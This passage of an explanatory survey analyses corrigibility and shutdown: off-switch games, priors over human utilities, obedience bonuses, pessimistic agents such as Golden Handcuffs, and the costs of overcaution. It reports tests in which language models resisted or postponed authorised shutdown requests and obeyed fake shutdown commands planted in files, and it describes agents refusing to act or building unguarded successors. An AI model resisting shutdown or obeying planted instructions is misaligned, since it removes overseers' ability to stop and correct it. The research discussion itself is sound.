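Proposition 4.1 guaranteed the result for the point estimate, since it covers the case of a noisy human and a robot with no uncertainty. The result is still a useful warning to designers, because the point-estimate robot started with a prior as uncertain as the others' and lost that uncertainty by keeping only the most probable utility function. The similarity of the other three methods is more informative, but the simulated people's utilities had the same general form as the robot's prior, so the experiment gives little indication of how the robots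 would treat people whose tastes the prior describes badly. The experiment also counts decisions without measuring how much utility the worse ones lost.

### People who cannot rank two options

This all assumes that the human has a single utility function and her inconsistent answers are mistakes. In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues considered someone who cares about two things that she cannot always weigh against each other. For example, if the cook cares about both taste and health, and one risotto is tastier while the other is healthier, she may consider them incomparable, which is different from considering them equally good.

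They suggest that if someone forces her to choose, she puts weight w on taste and 1 − w on health, and w varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the new recipe is better by 3 on taste and worse by 2 on health. She picks it whenever w is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time. If it were better on both taste and health, she would pick it every time.

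A robot that assumes she has a single utility function takes her average weights to be her real preferences. By those weights the new recipe is better by 0.5, so the robot treats the other 16% of her answers as errors. If it is certain of these numbers, it values deferring at 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 and acting at 0.5, so it acts without deferring to her. But she has made no mistake, because neither recipe is better than the other in her own view. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a rational person forced to rank incomparable options always looks irrational to such a robot, which never defers to her if it is certain of her utilities.

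They point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models this way, by asking people to pick the better of two answers, and they call the procedure "flawed from the start". That seems too strong in general, since many pairs of answers do have a clear winner. But the problem is worst for questions where values conflict, and those are questions on which we might especially want the system to check with a person.

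Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utilities at once, with a prior over each. The robot then counts one act as better than another only if it is better on every utility. Under this approach, no other option is better than deferring to a rational human, whether or not the robot is certain. This is weaker than the original result, because acting alone may also be an option that nothing beats, in which case the theory does not require the robot to defer. They expect such robots to defer more often in practice, because several utilities are harder to learn than one, which leaves more uncertainty.

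A person may also fail to rank two options because they are too close for her to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues modelled this case separately, with a human who declines to choose when the difference is below some threshold. They reached much the same conclusions as in Proposition 4.1.

### A prior drawn from Minecraft houses

A formula such as the squared-exponential kernel may work for preferences about butter, but it is hard to write one for goals as complicated as a house. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) based their prior on things people had made. Their assistance game is set in the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house out of blocks and an AI assistant helps without having seen the plan. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

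The goals came from an existing collection of houses whose builders could make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled some of them down to fit an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and kept a separate set for testing. During training, the assistant worked on randomly chosen houses, and its neural network learned to predict, from the moves so far, how likely each type of block was at each position. This let the researchers use a prior without writing it as a formula. The assistant then planned by simulating possible moves and averaging the reward over the network's predictions.

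To maintain this kind of prior, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the network for moving too far from its earlier predictions, because it tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building work fell from about 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap. A designer who wanted this assistant to be less certain would need to change the collection of houses or the training, because the prior has no variance setting to increase.

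With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen people who played with it also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human helper and 1.7 for an AI that imitated such a helper.

The assistant does not hold back much when it is unsure. It cannot ask for permission and has no off switch, so its only cautious option is to wait. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the correct height and removed the rest. Acting on a guess makes sense given the rewards. A correct block gains 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and anyone can break a misplaced block with a single action. A guess that is more likely right than wrong is therefore usually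 worth making, even if many other houses remain possible.

Two of the assistants that Laidlaw and colleagues used for comparison held back and helped little. One learned to predict human moves, acted only when it was highly confident, and built about 2% of the house. The other used a standard trial-and-error training method and ended up building almost nothing, because most of its early guesses had lost points. It had learned to avoid building in general, without working out that this particular player might object.

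The Minecraft assistant shows that designers can build a prior over very complicated goals from human data and that an assistant can plan with it. It cannot show whether such a prior produces deference where mistakes are permanent, because the game has no permanent mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a chat assistant the same way, with a large collection of task descriptions in place of the houses, and expect it would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions. Whether it would also ask before a risky step would depend partly on how many tasks in the collection belonged to users who would refuse that step.

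## Known facts about human utilities built into the prior

A designer may know some things about people's utilities before meeting any particular person. For example, there is a limit to what a night in a hotel is worth to anyone, and a person who says "shut down" presumably wants the robot to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues proposed using such knowledge to design priors that favour deferring, and they named two older papers as possible models. Alessio Benavoli wrote both papers, with other colleagues, about the engineering problem of estimating an unknown quantity from noisy measurements when the engineer knows that the quantity lies within certain limits.

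### Hard and soft limits

Suppose a designer knows that a booking's utility to any customer is between −20 and 20. One customer estimates its utility to her, and the error in such estimates has a standard deviation of 10. The standard method, least squares, uses a single estimate unchanged, even if it is 27, which is outside the known range.

Benavoli, Chisci and colleagues (2006), in *Hard-constrained vs. soft-constrained parameter estimation*, compared two ways of using the limits. A hard constraint is a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to every value within the limits and none to values outside them. They took the most probable value in the posterior, so an estimate of 27 becomes 20 and an estimate of 12 stays at 12. A soft constraint is a bell curve fitted to the limits, which makes values outside them unlikely but not impossible. A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation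 20 moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards 0, so 27 becomes 21.6 and 12 becomes 9.6. The soft method needs less computation.

The usual measure of accuracy here is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. A hard limit never makes this kind of estimate worse if the true value is within it, because it only moves estimates that are certainly too high or too low. How much it helps depends on how wide the limits are relative to the measurement uncertainty. If the true utility is 0, limits at −10 and 10 cut the mean squared error by almost half, while limits at −30 and 30 cut it by only about 0.5%.

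A soft limit can do harm even when the true value is within the limits, because it moves good estimates as well as bad ones. Benavoli, Chisci and Farina (2007), in *Estimation of constrained parameters with guaranteed MSE improvement*, showed how to choose the bell curve so that the mean squared error is lower than that of least squares for every true value within the limits. Their method handles many unknown quantities at once. For a single utility u between −L and L, and a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, a short calculation gives the condition. If the customer's error has standard deviation s, the soft method multiplies her estimate by k = σ²/(σ² + s²), and the mean squared error is

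k²s² + (1 − k)²u².

The first term comes from her error and the second from pulling the estimate towards 0. The sum is less than s², the mean squared error of least squares, exactly when u² < s² + 2σ². The designer therefore needs σ² greater than (L² − s²)/2 to cover every utility up to L. In the booking example, σ must be above about 12.2. With σ = 20, the mean squared error is 64 if the true utility is 0 and 80 if it is 20, compared with 100 for least squares.

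This guarantee is attractive for designing a prior over human utilities because it holds even if the bell curve doesn't match how utilities vary among real customers, as long as the limits are right. It fails outside the limits. If the booking is worth 40 to some customer, the mean squared error with σ = 20 is 128, which is worse than taking her estimate at face value.

### More accurate, but less inclined to ask

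Neither paper covers when a robot should ask for permission, and better accuracy can make it ask less. Suppose a customer estimates that a hotel is worth 0 to her, with an error whose standard deviation is 20, and she is rational at the off switch. If the robot knows of no limits on the hotel's utility, its posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 20, so Δ is about 8. Suppose the designer then adds hard limits of −10 and 60. The most probable utility is still 0, but the mean rises to about 10 because the lower limit rules out the worst outcomes, and Δ falls to about 1.4. If interrupting her lowers her utility by 2, the robot without the limits asks her first, while the robot with them books without asking.

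The posterior average matters here because the robot maximises expected utility. A post on the forum of the statistics program Stan, *Interval constraints affect posterior means*, warns that hard limits can shift this average even when they leave the most probable value unchanged. The shift can make estimates more accurate. *A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* (2012) cites Katz's proof that, for a quantity with a known lower limit and normally distributed errors, the posterior average under a flat prior above the limit is at least as accurate as the raw measurement for every possible true value. A lower limit on utility can therefore improve the robot's estimates while reducing its reason to ask.

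An upper limit can have the opposite effect. The table shows what happens when we change one or both ends of the range in Rob's original prior for the expensive hotel, assuming Alice is rational.

| Range of the uniform prior | Average utility | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 8 |
| −40 to 40 | 0 | 10 |
| −10 to 60 | 25 | 0.7 |
| 5 to 60 | 32.5 | 0 |

Knowing that a hotel can't be worth more than 40 gives Rob more reason to ask, because the chance that booking would be a mistake rises from 40% to 50%. Knowing that it can't be worse than −10 gives him less reason. In the last row, the prior gives zero probability to booking being a mistake, so Rob gains nothing by asking. No evidence could change that, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the last row gives a Δ of about 0.1, and enough bad news from Alice could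 still raise it. A designer who isn't sure of the limits should therefore prefer the bell curve.

Benavoli and colleagues gave their robot a Gaussian process prior, which consists of bell curves and so cannot contain a hard limit directly. *Setting hard constraints through parameter transformations*, from the documentation for the statistics toolbox VBA, describes a common workaround, which is to pass the bell-curve variable through an S-shaped function whose output always stays within the limits.

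A soft prior centred on 0 can make a robot more willing to ask even though it reduces the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the customer estimates that the hotel is worth 40, again with an error that has a standard deviation of 20. With a flat prior, the robot's posterior has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and Δ is about 0.2. With a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the posterior has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 9, and Δ is about 0.9. The second robot is more certain of the utility but much less confident that booking is better than doing nothing. The soft prior helps only if the customer is reliable. If her judgement at the switch also has an error with a standard deviation of 20, the robot books without asking under either prior.

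The 2007 method could be useful if a designer chose the bell curve to guarantee that the robot asks whenever the stakes are high, rather than to guarantee accuracy for every utility within known limits. Benavoli and colleagues suggested that similar approaches "could be explored" but did not develop the idea in their December 2025 paper, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

### A bonus for obeying

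The December paper fixes one fact in advance: a person who tells the robot to shut down or stay on prefers that outcome. Benavoli and colleagues do not call this a prior, but it works like a hard constraint, because the robot gives no probability to her wanting the opposite.

In their model, every act has two parts. The first, a, is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on. The second, x, is what happens to the task. The human's command, a*, is also 1 or 0. They set three requirements:

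1. If she says "shut down", the robot never prefers to stay on.
2. If she says "stay on", the robot never prefers to shut down.
3. Preferences about the task do not depend on whether the robot shuts down, and preferences about shutdown do not depend on the task.

The third requirement means that utility must be the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. If the shutdown part always favoured being off, the robot would switch itself off while she still wanted it to work. If it always favoured being on, the robot would ignore her when she told it to stop. The shutdown part must therefore depend on her command. They propose a bonus, γ, for obeying:

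utility = T(x) + γ if a = a*, and T(x) otherwise,

where T(x) is the utility of the task. The bonus must be greater than the largest possible difference in T between two outcomes.

For example, if task utilities run from 0 to 10, a bonus of γ = 11 is enough. When the human says "shut down", obeying is worth at least 0 + 11 = 11 and disobeying at most 10. But if the robot has three such tasks and she tells it to shut down before it starts, obeying may be worth only 11, while staying on to finish them could be worth 30. The bonus then has to be more than 30. With k tasks it has to be more than 10k, and the designer does not know how many tasks the robot will have.

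An infinite bonus for obeying would outweigh any number of tasks, but infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 0, so an obedient robot would have no reason to prefer a good result to a worthless one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the sum of bonus and task utility with a lexicographic utility, a ranked list in which the second entry counts only when the first is tied. The first entry is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the utility of its tasks. The robot always puts obeying first, and among obedient acts it picks the one that does the tasks best.

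Such preferences are called non-Archimedean. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means a small positive amount added to itself enough times exceeds any larger amount. The ranked list lacks this property because no number of completed tasks adds up to one act of obedience.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a related complaint about deep learning. Engineers often enforce a requirement by adding a penalty with a fixed weight to the training objective, which trades the requirement off against the task. A large enough γ avoids this trade-off if task utilities have a known limit and the robot maximises perfectly, but neither condition is safe to assume for a trained neural network.

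### Why not learn the rule from data?

The robot could try to learn from the human's choices that her command matters, the way it learns her other preferences. Benavoli and colleagues explain how this can fail even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose the data contain 100 of her choices between the robot being on and being off, but no record of what she had told it. In 70 of them, she wanted it on. The robot learns that being on is generally better and will resist when she tells it to shut down. If she had wanted it off in most of them, it would have learned to shut itself down while she still needed it.

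Recording her commands solves the problem only if there are enough examples for the robot to learn that the right choice reverses with the command and doesn't depend on the task. The data also cannot show that obedience outranks everything else. At most, they can show that the bonus γ is greater than the largest task difference in any comparison she has made, so choices about single tasks would not distinguish a bonus of 11 from one of 31.

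Benavoli and colleagues think it is more sensible to build in the shutdown rule and let the robot learn only the task utilities. This resembles Ryan Carey's argument that shutdown should depend on a small verified component rather than on the whole prior being right. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement a lexicographic utility to future work.

### What the rule leaves open

The rule guarantees that the robot will obey a command to shut down, but it gives the robot no reason to ask before acting. In the version of the model where the robot can also defer, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human makes mistakes about tasks but never about shutdown, and they apply their earlier results to the second entry in the list. If its prior over task utilities makes Δ negative, a robot that the human has told to stay on may therefore still carry out a risky plan without proposing it first,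 and she can stop it only if she notices in time.

The rule also becomes awkward when the robot can't be sure of the effects of its actions. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot whose first priority is never to kill anyone could not drive to fetch coffee, because any drive could cause a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and designers can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

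Even so, a real robot can only change the probability of shutdown. If the human says "stay on" and the robot ranks the probability of obeying above everything else, it would abandon all its useful work to reduce the chance of an accidental power cut by one in a million. With a finite bonus of 31 for obeying, that reduction would be worth only 0.000031, so the robot would keep working. A very large finite bonus may therefore be more practical than a strict ranking, although it brings back the problem of choosing how large to make it.

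### Rewarding the robot for waiting

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference itself a goal. The robot has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In the one-round game, the robot scores +1 on the first objective if it waits for the human's decision and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.

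The robot's utility is a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Nayebi calls it lexicographic, but the weights are finite numbers, so it works more like the bonus γ than like a strict ranking. Waiting raises the first score by 2, which is worth 2α₁. If task utilities lie between −B and B, the truthfulness, impact and task scores can together favour not waiting by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The robot therefore always waits if

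α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

With B = 10 and weights of 22, 21 and 1 on truthfulness, low impact and the task, α₁ must be more than 42.5. The second objective doesn't appear in the condition because the robot meets it automatically in the one-round game. Nayebi counts a switch as working if pressing it leads to a state in a given set, and that set already includes every result of pressing it.

Nayebi states in Theorem 1 that with this condition and two similar ones, every optimal robot waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and does its task as well as those priorities allow. The robot waits even if it is sure of the human's utility and knows that she makes mistakes, whereas the robots in the off-switch game stop deferring in that case. In Filan's terms, this is uncalculated deference, and it comes from the robot's goals, not from its prior.

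But the robot also waits when waiting does harm. In the earlier example with a very noisy human (μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and s = 10), letting her decide lowered the average utility from 1 to 0.55. Nayebi's robot would still let her decide every time, and it would also defer to the toddler in the self-driving car. Nayebi proves that a robot can meet the corrigibility criteria and still do more harm than good on average. The theorem on net benefit rules this out by assuming that the human always switches the robot off when she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

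A second theorem allows for errors in the robot's learned utility and in its planning. The probability that the robot acts alone, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times ε, which combines the two errors. The constant is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. But the error in the learned utility is measured as the largest error across all possible situations, including those unlike anything in training, so developers would find it hard to keep small. Nayebi accepts that covering enough situations in the training data is the main remaining problem.

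### Is the cost worth paying?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such measures are worthwhile. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that the usual arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown need more assumptions and evidence than their supporters have given. If the danger is smaller than they think, developers may be sacrificing too much performance for safety, a loss called a "safety tax".

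Thorstad's example is a method by Carissa Cullen and others (2026), which trains an agent to have no preference between longer and shorter periods of operation. The agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to gain three extra moves. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. Cullen's agent presses it only about half the time, because it has learned to choose at random between a short run and a long one. It gives up the extra moves just as often however many coins they would bring, so the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and others accept this loss in exchange for safer behaviour around shutdown.

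The objection applies less well to the lexicographic robot, which Thorstad doesn't discuss. That robot has no reason to cut its work short unless the human tells it to. If it has three tasks worth 10 each and she stops it after the first, she loses 20, but she chose to stop it. The main losses come from commands given by mistake or by the wrong person. Thorstad also argues that an agent that respects human preferences could generally prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when asked. The bonus γ describes this kind of preference. The objection is stronger against Nayebi's robot, which waits for approval every time. If each wait lowers the human's utility by 0.01, a robot that takes 1,000 actions a day lowers it by 10 a day.

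A small performance loss can be worth accepting to avoid a very unlikely disaster. Suppose a method gives up 1% of everything that AI systems produce, and a failed shutdown would do damage equal to 100 times their total output. The method is worth using if it lowers the probability of that failure by more than 1 in 10,000. Thorstad would reply that nobody has shown the probability to be that high, and cites a test in which clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models, with almost no downside. But that test involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence about how a system would behave when much more depended on its task. A rule that reduces performance only when a person gives the shutdown command seems worth having even if the danger is small, but a rule that slows down every action is harder to justify.

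The newest tests of language models suggest that resistance is uncommon but not negligible. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work to test whether seven models would stop. Each model could check a signature to confirm that a request came from its authorised operator. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set. Some models kept working after confirming the signature. Kimi K3, for example, asked to postpone a shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it, much as a robot would if its bonus for obeying were too small.

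These models have no explicit prior over human utilities, and Biyani and colleagues did not test whether the models would try to prevent a request from being made. But the results reveal a difficulty for any rule that starts from what "shut down" means, because the robot must first know who is speaking. Without the signature check, Fable 5 did not comply with 23% of requests on command-line tasks. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results the models read while working, Fable 5 stopped for 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely ignored a real request, stopped for 26.

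## Priors that give weight to catastrophe

A robot that follows a rule about shutdown commands can still act without asking. A designer who wants it to ask first could instead give it a prior that assigns some probability to the action being catastrophic. This is perhaps the simplest candidate for the kind of prior that Benavoli and colleagues were looking for.

### A one per cent chance of disaster

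Suppose a robot's prior gives an action a 99% chance of being worth +45 and a 1% chance of being worth −L, where L is the size of the disaster. The human gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the action is good or disastrous. The payoffs of the off-switch game then give the expected utility of each option:

- Acting is worth 0.99 × 45 − 0.01 × L = 44.55 − 0.01L.
- Switching off is worth 0.
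- Deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.99 × 45 − 0.05 × 0.01 × L, or about 42.32 − 0.0005L.

Deferring is best only when L lies between about 234 and 84,600. Below that range, the robot acts alone, because the human's mistaken refusals would lose more than her correct ones would save. Above it, the robot switches itself off, because she would still approve one disaster in twenty, and that risk outweighs the action's possible gains.

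If her error rate is e, the range runs from 4,455e/(1 − e) to 4,455(1 − e)/e. It narrows as she becomes less reliable.

| Human's error rate | Smallest L at which the robot defers | Largest L at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 441,000 |
| 5% | 234 | 84,600 |
| 20% | 1,114 | 17,820 |
| 40% | 2,970 | 6,680 |
| 50% | 4,455 | 4,455 |

At 50% her answers carry no information and the range closes to a single point, where all three options are worth 0.

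A designer who knows the size of the disaster can do the same calculation for its probability. With L = 10,000 and an error rate of 5%, the robot defers if its prior probability of disaster is between about 0.024% and 7.9%. So a small probability of disaster can make a robot defer, but a designer who keeps adding worse disasters to the prior as a precaution ends up with a robot that does nothing.

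The upper limit comes from assuming that the human's error rate stays at 5% however much is at stake. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes fewer errors as the stakes rise. If she has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing an action worth 45, her chance of approving one worth −234 is less than one in a million. The robot then defers to her for every L above about 223, rather than switching itself off when L is very large.

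The better assumption depends on why people make mistakes. A person who presses the wrong button will probably take more care when the stakes are high. But if she approves a dangerous plan because she doesn't understand it, the size of the danger won't help her avoid the mistake. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a person may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust her never to carry it out herself.

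### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's agent sometimes lets a mentor choose its next action instead of asking for approval. The mentor can be a person or a computer program that the designers already trust.

The agent's prior covers world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe after any series of actions and what reward, a number from 0 to 1, it will receive. In one world-model the reward might depend on how satisfied the operators are, and in another on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. A prior over world-models therefore includes a prior over what the agent's operators want. At each step the agent does the following:

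1. It updates the probabilities of its world-models by Bayes' rule and takes the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designer sets.
2. It values each plan by the expected reward in whichever of those world-models is worst for that plan, with later rewards counting for less. It picks the plan with the highest such value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this beats the value from step 2 by more than a random margin, it hands over. It also hands over whenever the value from step 2 is 0.

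A small example shows what β does. The table gives the expected reward of two plans in three world-models.

| World-model | Probability | New plan | Familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 7% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would choose the new plan, which averages 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the familiar plan. With β = 0.95, Cohen and Hutter's agent considers only A and B, and it also chooses the new plan. With β = 0.98, it also considers C. The new plan's worst case is then 0 and the familiar plan's is 0.5, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

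Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. One possible world-model matches the real world exactly until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, this model and the true one make identical predictions, so no evidence can move the ratio of their probabilities from its prior value, c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always has to consider this model, and any plan that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either picks another plan or defers to a human.

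The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the designer needs a β of at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with a higher w. If that raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

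The theorem is attractive because designers don't have to define, or even think of, the disasters it guards against. It does require a limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened, so that the prior can include the matching doom model. The true world must also be among the agent's world-models. The guarantee depends on the mentor, who may still cause E, and it offers no protection once E has happened.

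The theorem is harder to apply to slow disasters, which Cohen discussed in a forum post under the name michaelcohen (2020), also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. An action that makes E likely to happen later is itself an event, so the theorem could cover it, but recognising such an action may take more computation than the designer's limit allows.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, while the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to 0. This requires the mentor's behaviour to be among the agent's mentor-models and the actual rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The agent can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions with rewards 1 and 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever β is. These results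 don't show how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

Cohen and Hutter admit that nobody could run the agent except with a very simple set of world-models. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen, also wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to trust. Rohin Shah commented that it might always defer. The paper, however, suggests that people very often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, which an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit. That may be so, but the calculation above uses a much stricter β of 0.9999999.

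### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build pessimism into the agent's prior. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior includes world-models in which the reward can fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it sticks to familiar behavior. It then avoids trying something new, because it believes this could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it far below zero.

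When in control, this agent maximises expected reward. In the example above, suppose the new plan earns −10 in world-model C instead of 0. Its expected reward falls from 0.87 to 0.57, below the familiar plan's 0.60. Ordinary averaging now leads the agent to choose the cautious, familiar plan, which Cohen and Hutter's agent chose only when β was 0.98.

The prior covers every world-model that a computer program can describe, and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. So for any easily described event, it gives noticeable weight to a model in which the reward is −L forever once that event first occurs. This lets the agent be wary of events that its designers never listed.

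The agent hands over control in two cases. The first is a safety trigger, in which a mentor takes the next step if the predicted value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less. Since no reward exceeds 1, this must happen once the agent assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to receiving a reward of −L forever. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

In the second case, the agent hands over at random, which lets it learn from its mentors. At step t it does so with probability t^(−1/3), for a stretch of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. The mentors' share of steps eventually falls towards zero, but slowly. If the agent values a reward 1% less for each step of delay, a mentor acts about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion.

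One of Ebtekar and Cohen's two main results, on safety, is that if L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent never causes an event E until a mentor has done so. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can detect E, and C is a constant. The 2020 theorem allowed a small probability of failure, but this one allows none. A larger L can also keep the agent from repeating an event that has happened only a few times, because it makes the agent wait for more precedents. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, E must have happened 36 times before the agent will cause it.

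The other result limits how often the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor. The number of such steps among the first T grows only a little faster than T^(2/3), so their share of the total shrinks toward zero. The safety trigger is expected to fire at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) times, where γ is the factor by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward and w is again the prior probability of the true world-model.

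Safety requires a large L, but the limit on safety hand-overs grows in proportion to L. To guard against an event that takes a 100-bit program to detect, about the length of a dozen letters of text, L would have to be about 10^30 even if C were zero. The limit would then be far more steps than any agent will ever take. The agent may need much less help than the limit allows, but the theorem can't show that. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to establish whether some value of L is both safe and useful.

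Ebtekar and Cohen assume that a mentor knows at least one safe action at each moment, but not that the mentor can recognise every catastrophe. They also assume that a mentor is always ready to take over, and that no mentor ever causes the bad event. They concede that the last condition may be hard to meet, since each mentor inherits the situation that previous actions created. For example, a careful driver who takes the wheel during a skid may still crash.

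They also list problems that even perfect mentors would not solve. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers too many world-models. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Pessimistic beliefs and pessimistic rules

Both designs make the robot cautious, and Shah's comment explains why one or the other is necessary. In an earlier method called inverse reward design, a robot that meets a kind of ground it has never seen, such as lava, concludes only that the reward for crossing it is uncertain. The average is still 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward has no reason to go round. The designer has to either change the prior to lower the average, or change how the robot decides so that it gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

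Changing the prior keeps the decision rule simple, and the agent weighs a disaster by its probability. But the agent has to believe something its designers know is false. They control the reward signal and can be sure that it never falls below 0, yet the agent must treat −L as a real possibility. This resembles the designer who widened a bell curve beyond what the market research supported.

A pessimistic rule can work with an undistorted prior, but it treats probabilities crudely. With β = 0.95, the agent may ignore a disaster with a 4% probability, and it gives equal weight to disasters with probabilities of 10% and 60% once it considers both. Some risk-averse rules also give an agent reason to avoid free information, which is a problem if the robot is supposed to ask questions.

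The pessimism itself does not make the agent turn to a human in either design. In the worked example, a very large L led the robot to switch itself off because it took the human's errors into account. The Golden Handcuffs agent does not consider a mentor's errors. It plans as if no mentor would ever take over, and its program then hands control to a mentor whenever the predicted value is too low, which works however large L is. In Filan's terms, the prior determines when the agent defers, but the deference itself is uncalculated. Such an agent would also hand control to an incompetent mentor.

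### When caution or deference does harm

An agent that avoids everything unprecedented will also avoid good things, such as curing a disease that nobody has cured before. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot tell good new events from bad ones, and may be unable to achieve more than its mentors can. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can first establish that these are safe.

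In unfamiliar surroundings, caution can stop an agent from acting at all. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent with no mentor that can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or carry out a task. The reward for the task is at most 1 but has no lower limit. It changes only gradually between similar situations, and the agent knows that the task goes well in the most familiar situation.

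Some caution is provably necessary. An agent that always tries the task in the first round, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if very strange situations are common enough.

They also proved that caution has limits. Suppose there are T rounds, every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, and the reward can fall by up to 1 for each unit of distance. The task might be worth 1 every time, or it might be worth 1 − T. An agent that never tries the task could miss a total reward of T, but trying it even once could lose T − 1. The agent can't find out which case it is in without trying the task, so the only safe course is never to try it. When situations come from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's cautious algorithm does learn to act well, though the guarantee is weak when each situation has many features.

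A mentor can break this deadlock. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent on its own can only guess which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent.

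But an agent that does as well as its mentor may still do badly. If the mentor picks the wrong action in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that follows it ends up in Hell and still counts as a success by this measure. Plaut and colleagues mention a stronger result by Kosoy (2019), in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible even with an imperfect mentor. The mentor must take only safe actions and must sometimes take the best one, and the result covers only a finite number of situations. Liaw and Plaut add that giving every AI system a human supervisor may be impractical as the number of systems grows.

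Too much deference can also be dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, gives the example of a powerful AI system that manages a city's electrical grid. If the system lets a single person decide to shut it down, many people could suffer or die.

This danger doesn't appear in the off-switch game because the game sets the utility of switching off at 0. Suppose that the action in the worked example is to keep the grid running, and that a blackout has a utility of −10,000. The person is still wrong 5% of the time, so she will sometimes black out the city needlessly. Deferring is now better than acting alone only if L is above about 62,300, compared with 234 when switching off had a utility of 0. If L is 20,000, acting alone has an expected utility of about −155 and deferring about −558. A robot that defers whenever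 its prior contains a large enough disaster would therefore make this city less safe.

Asking more people would help. If two people judge independently, each with a 5% error rate, and the robot shuts down only when both tell it to, deferring is worthwhile when L is above about 12,800. The improvement would be smaller if both people relied on the same faulty instrument.

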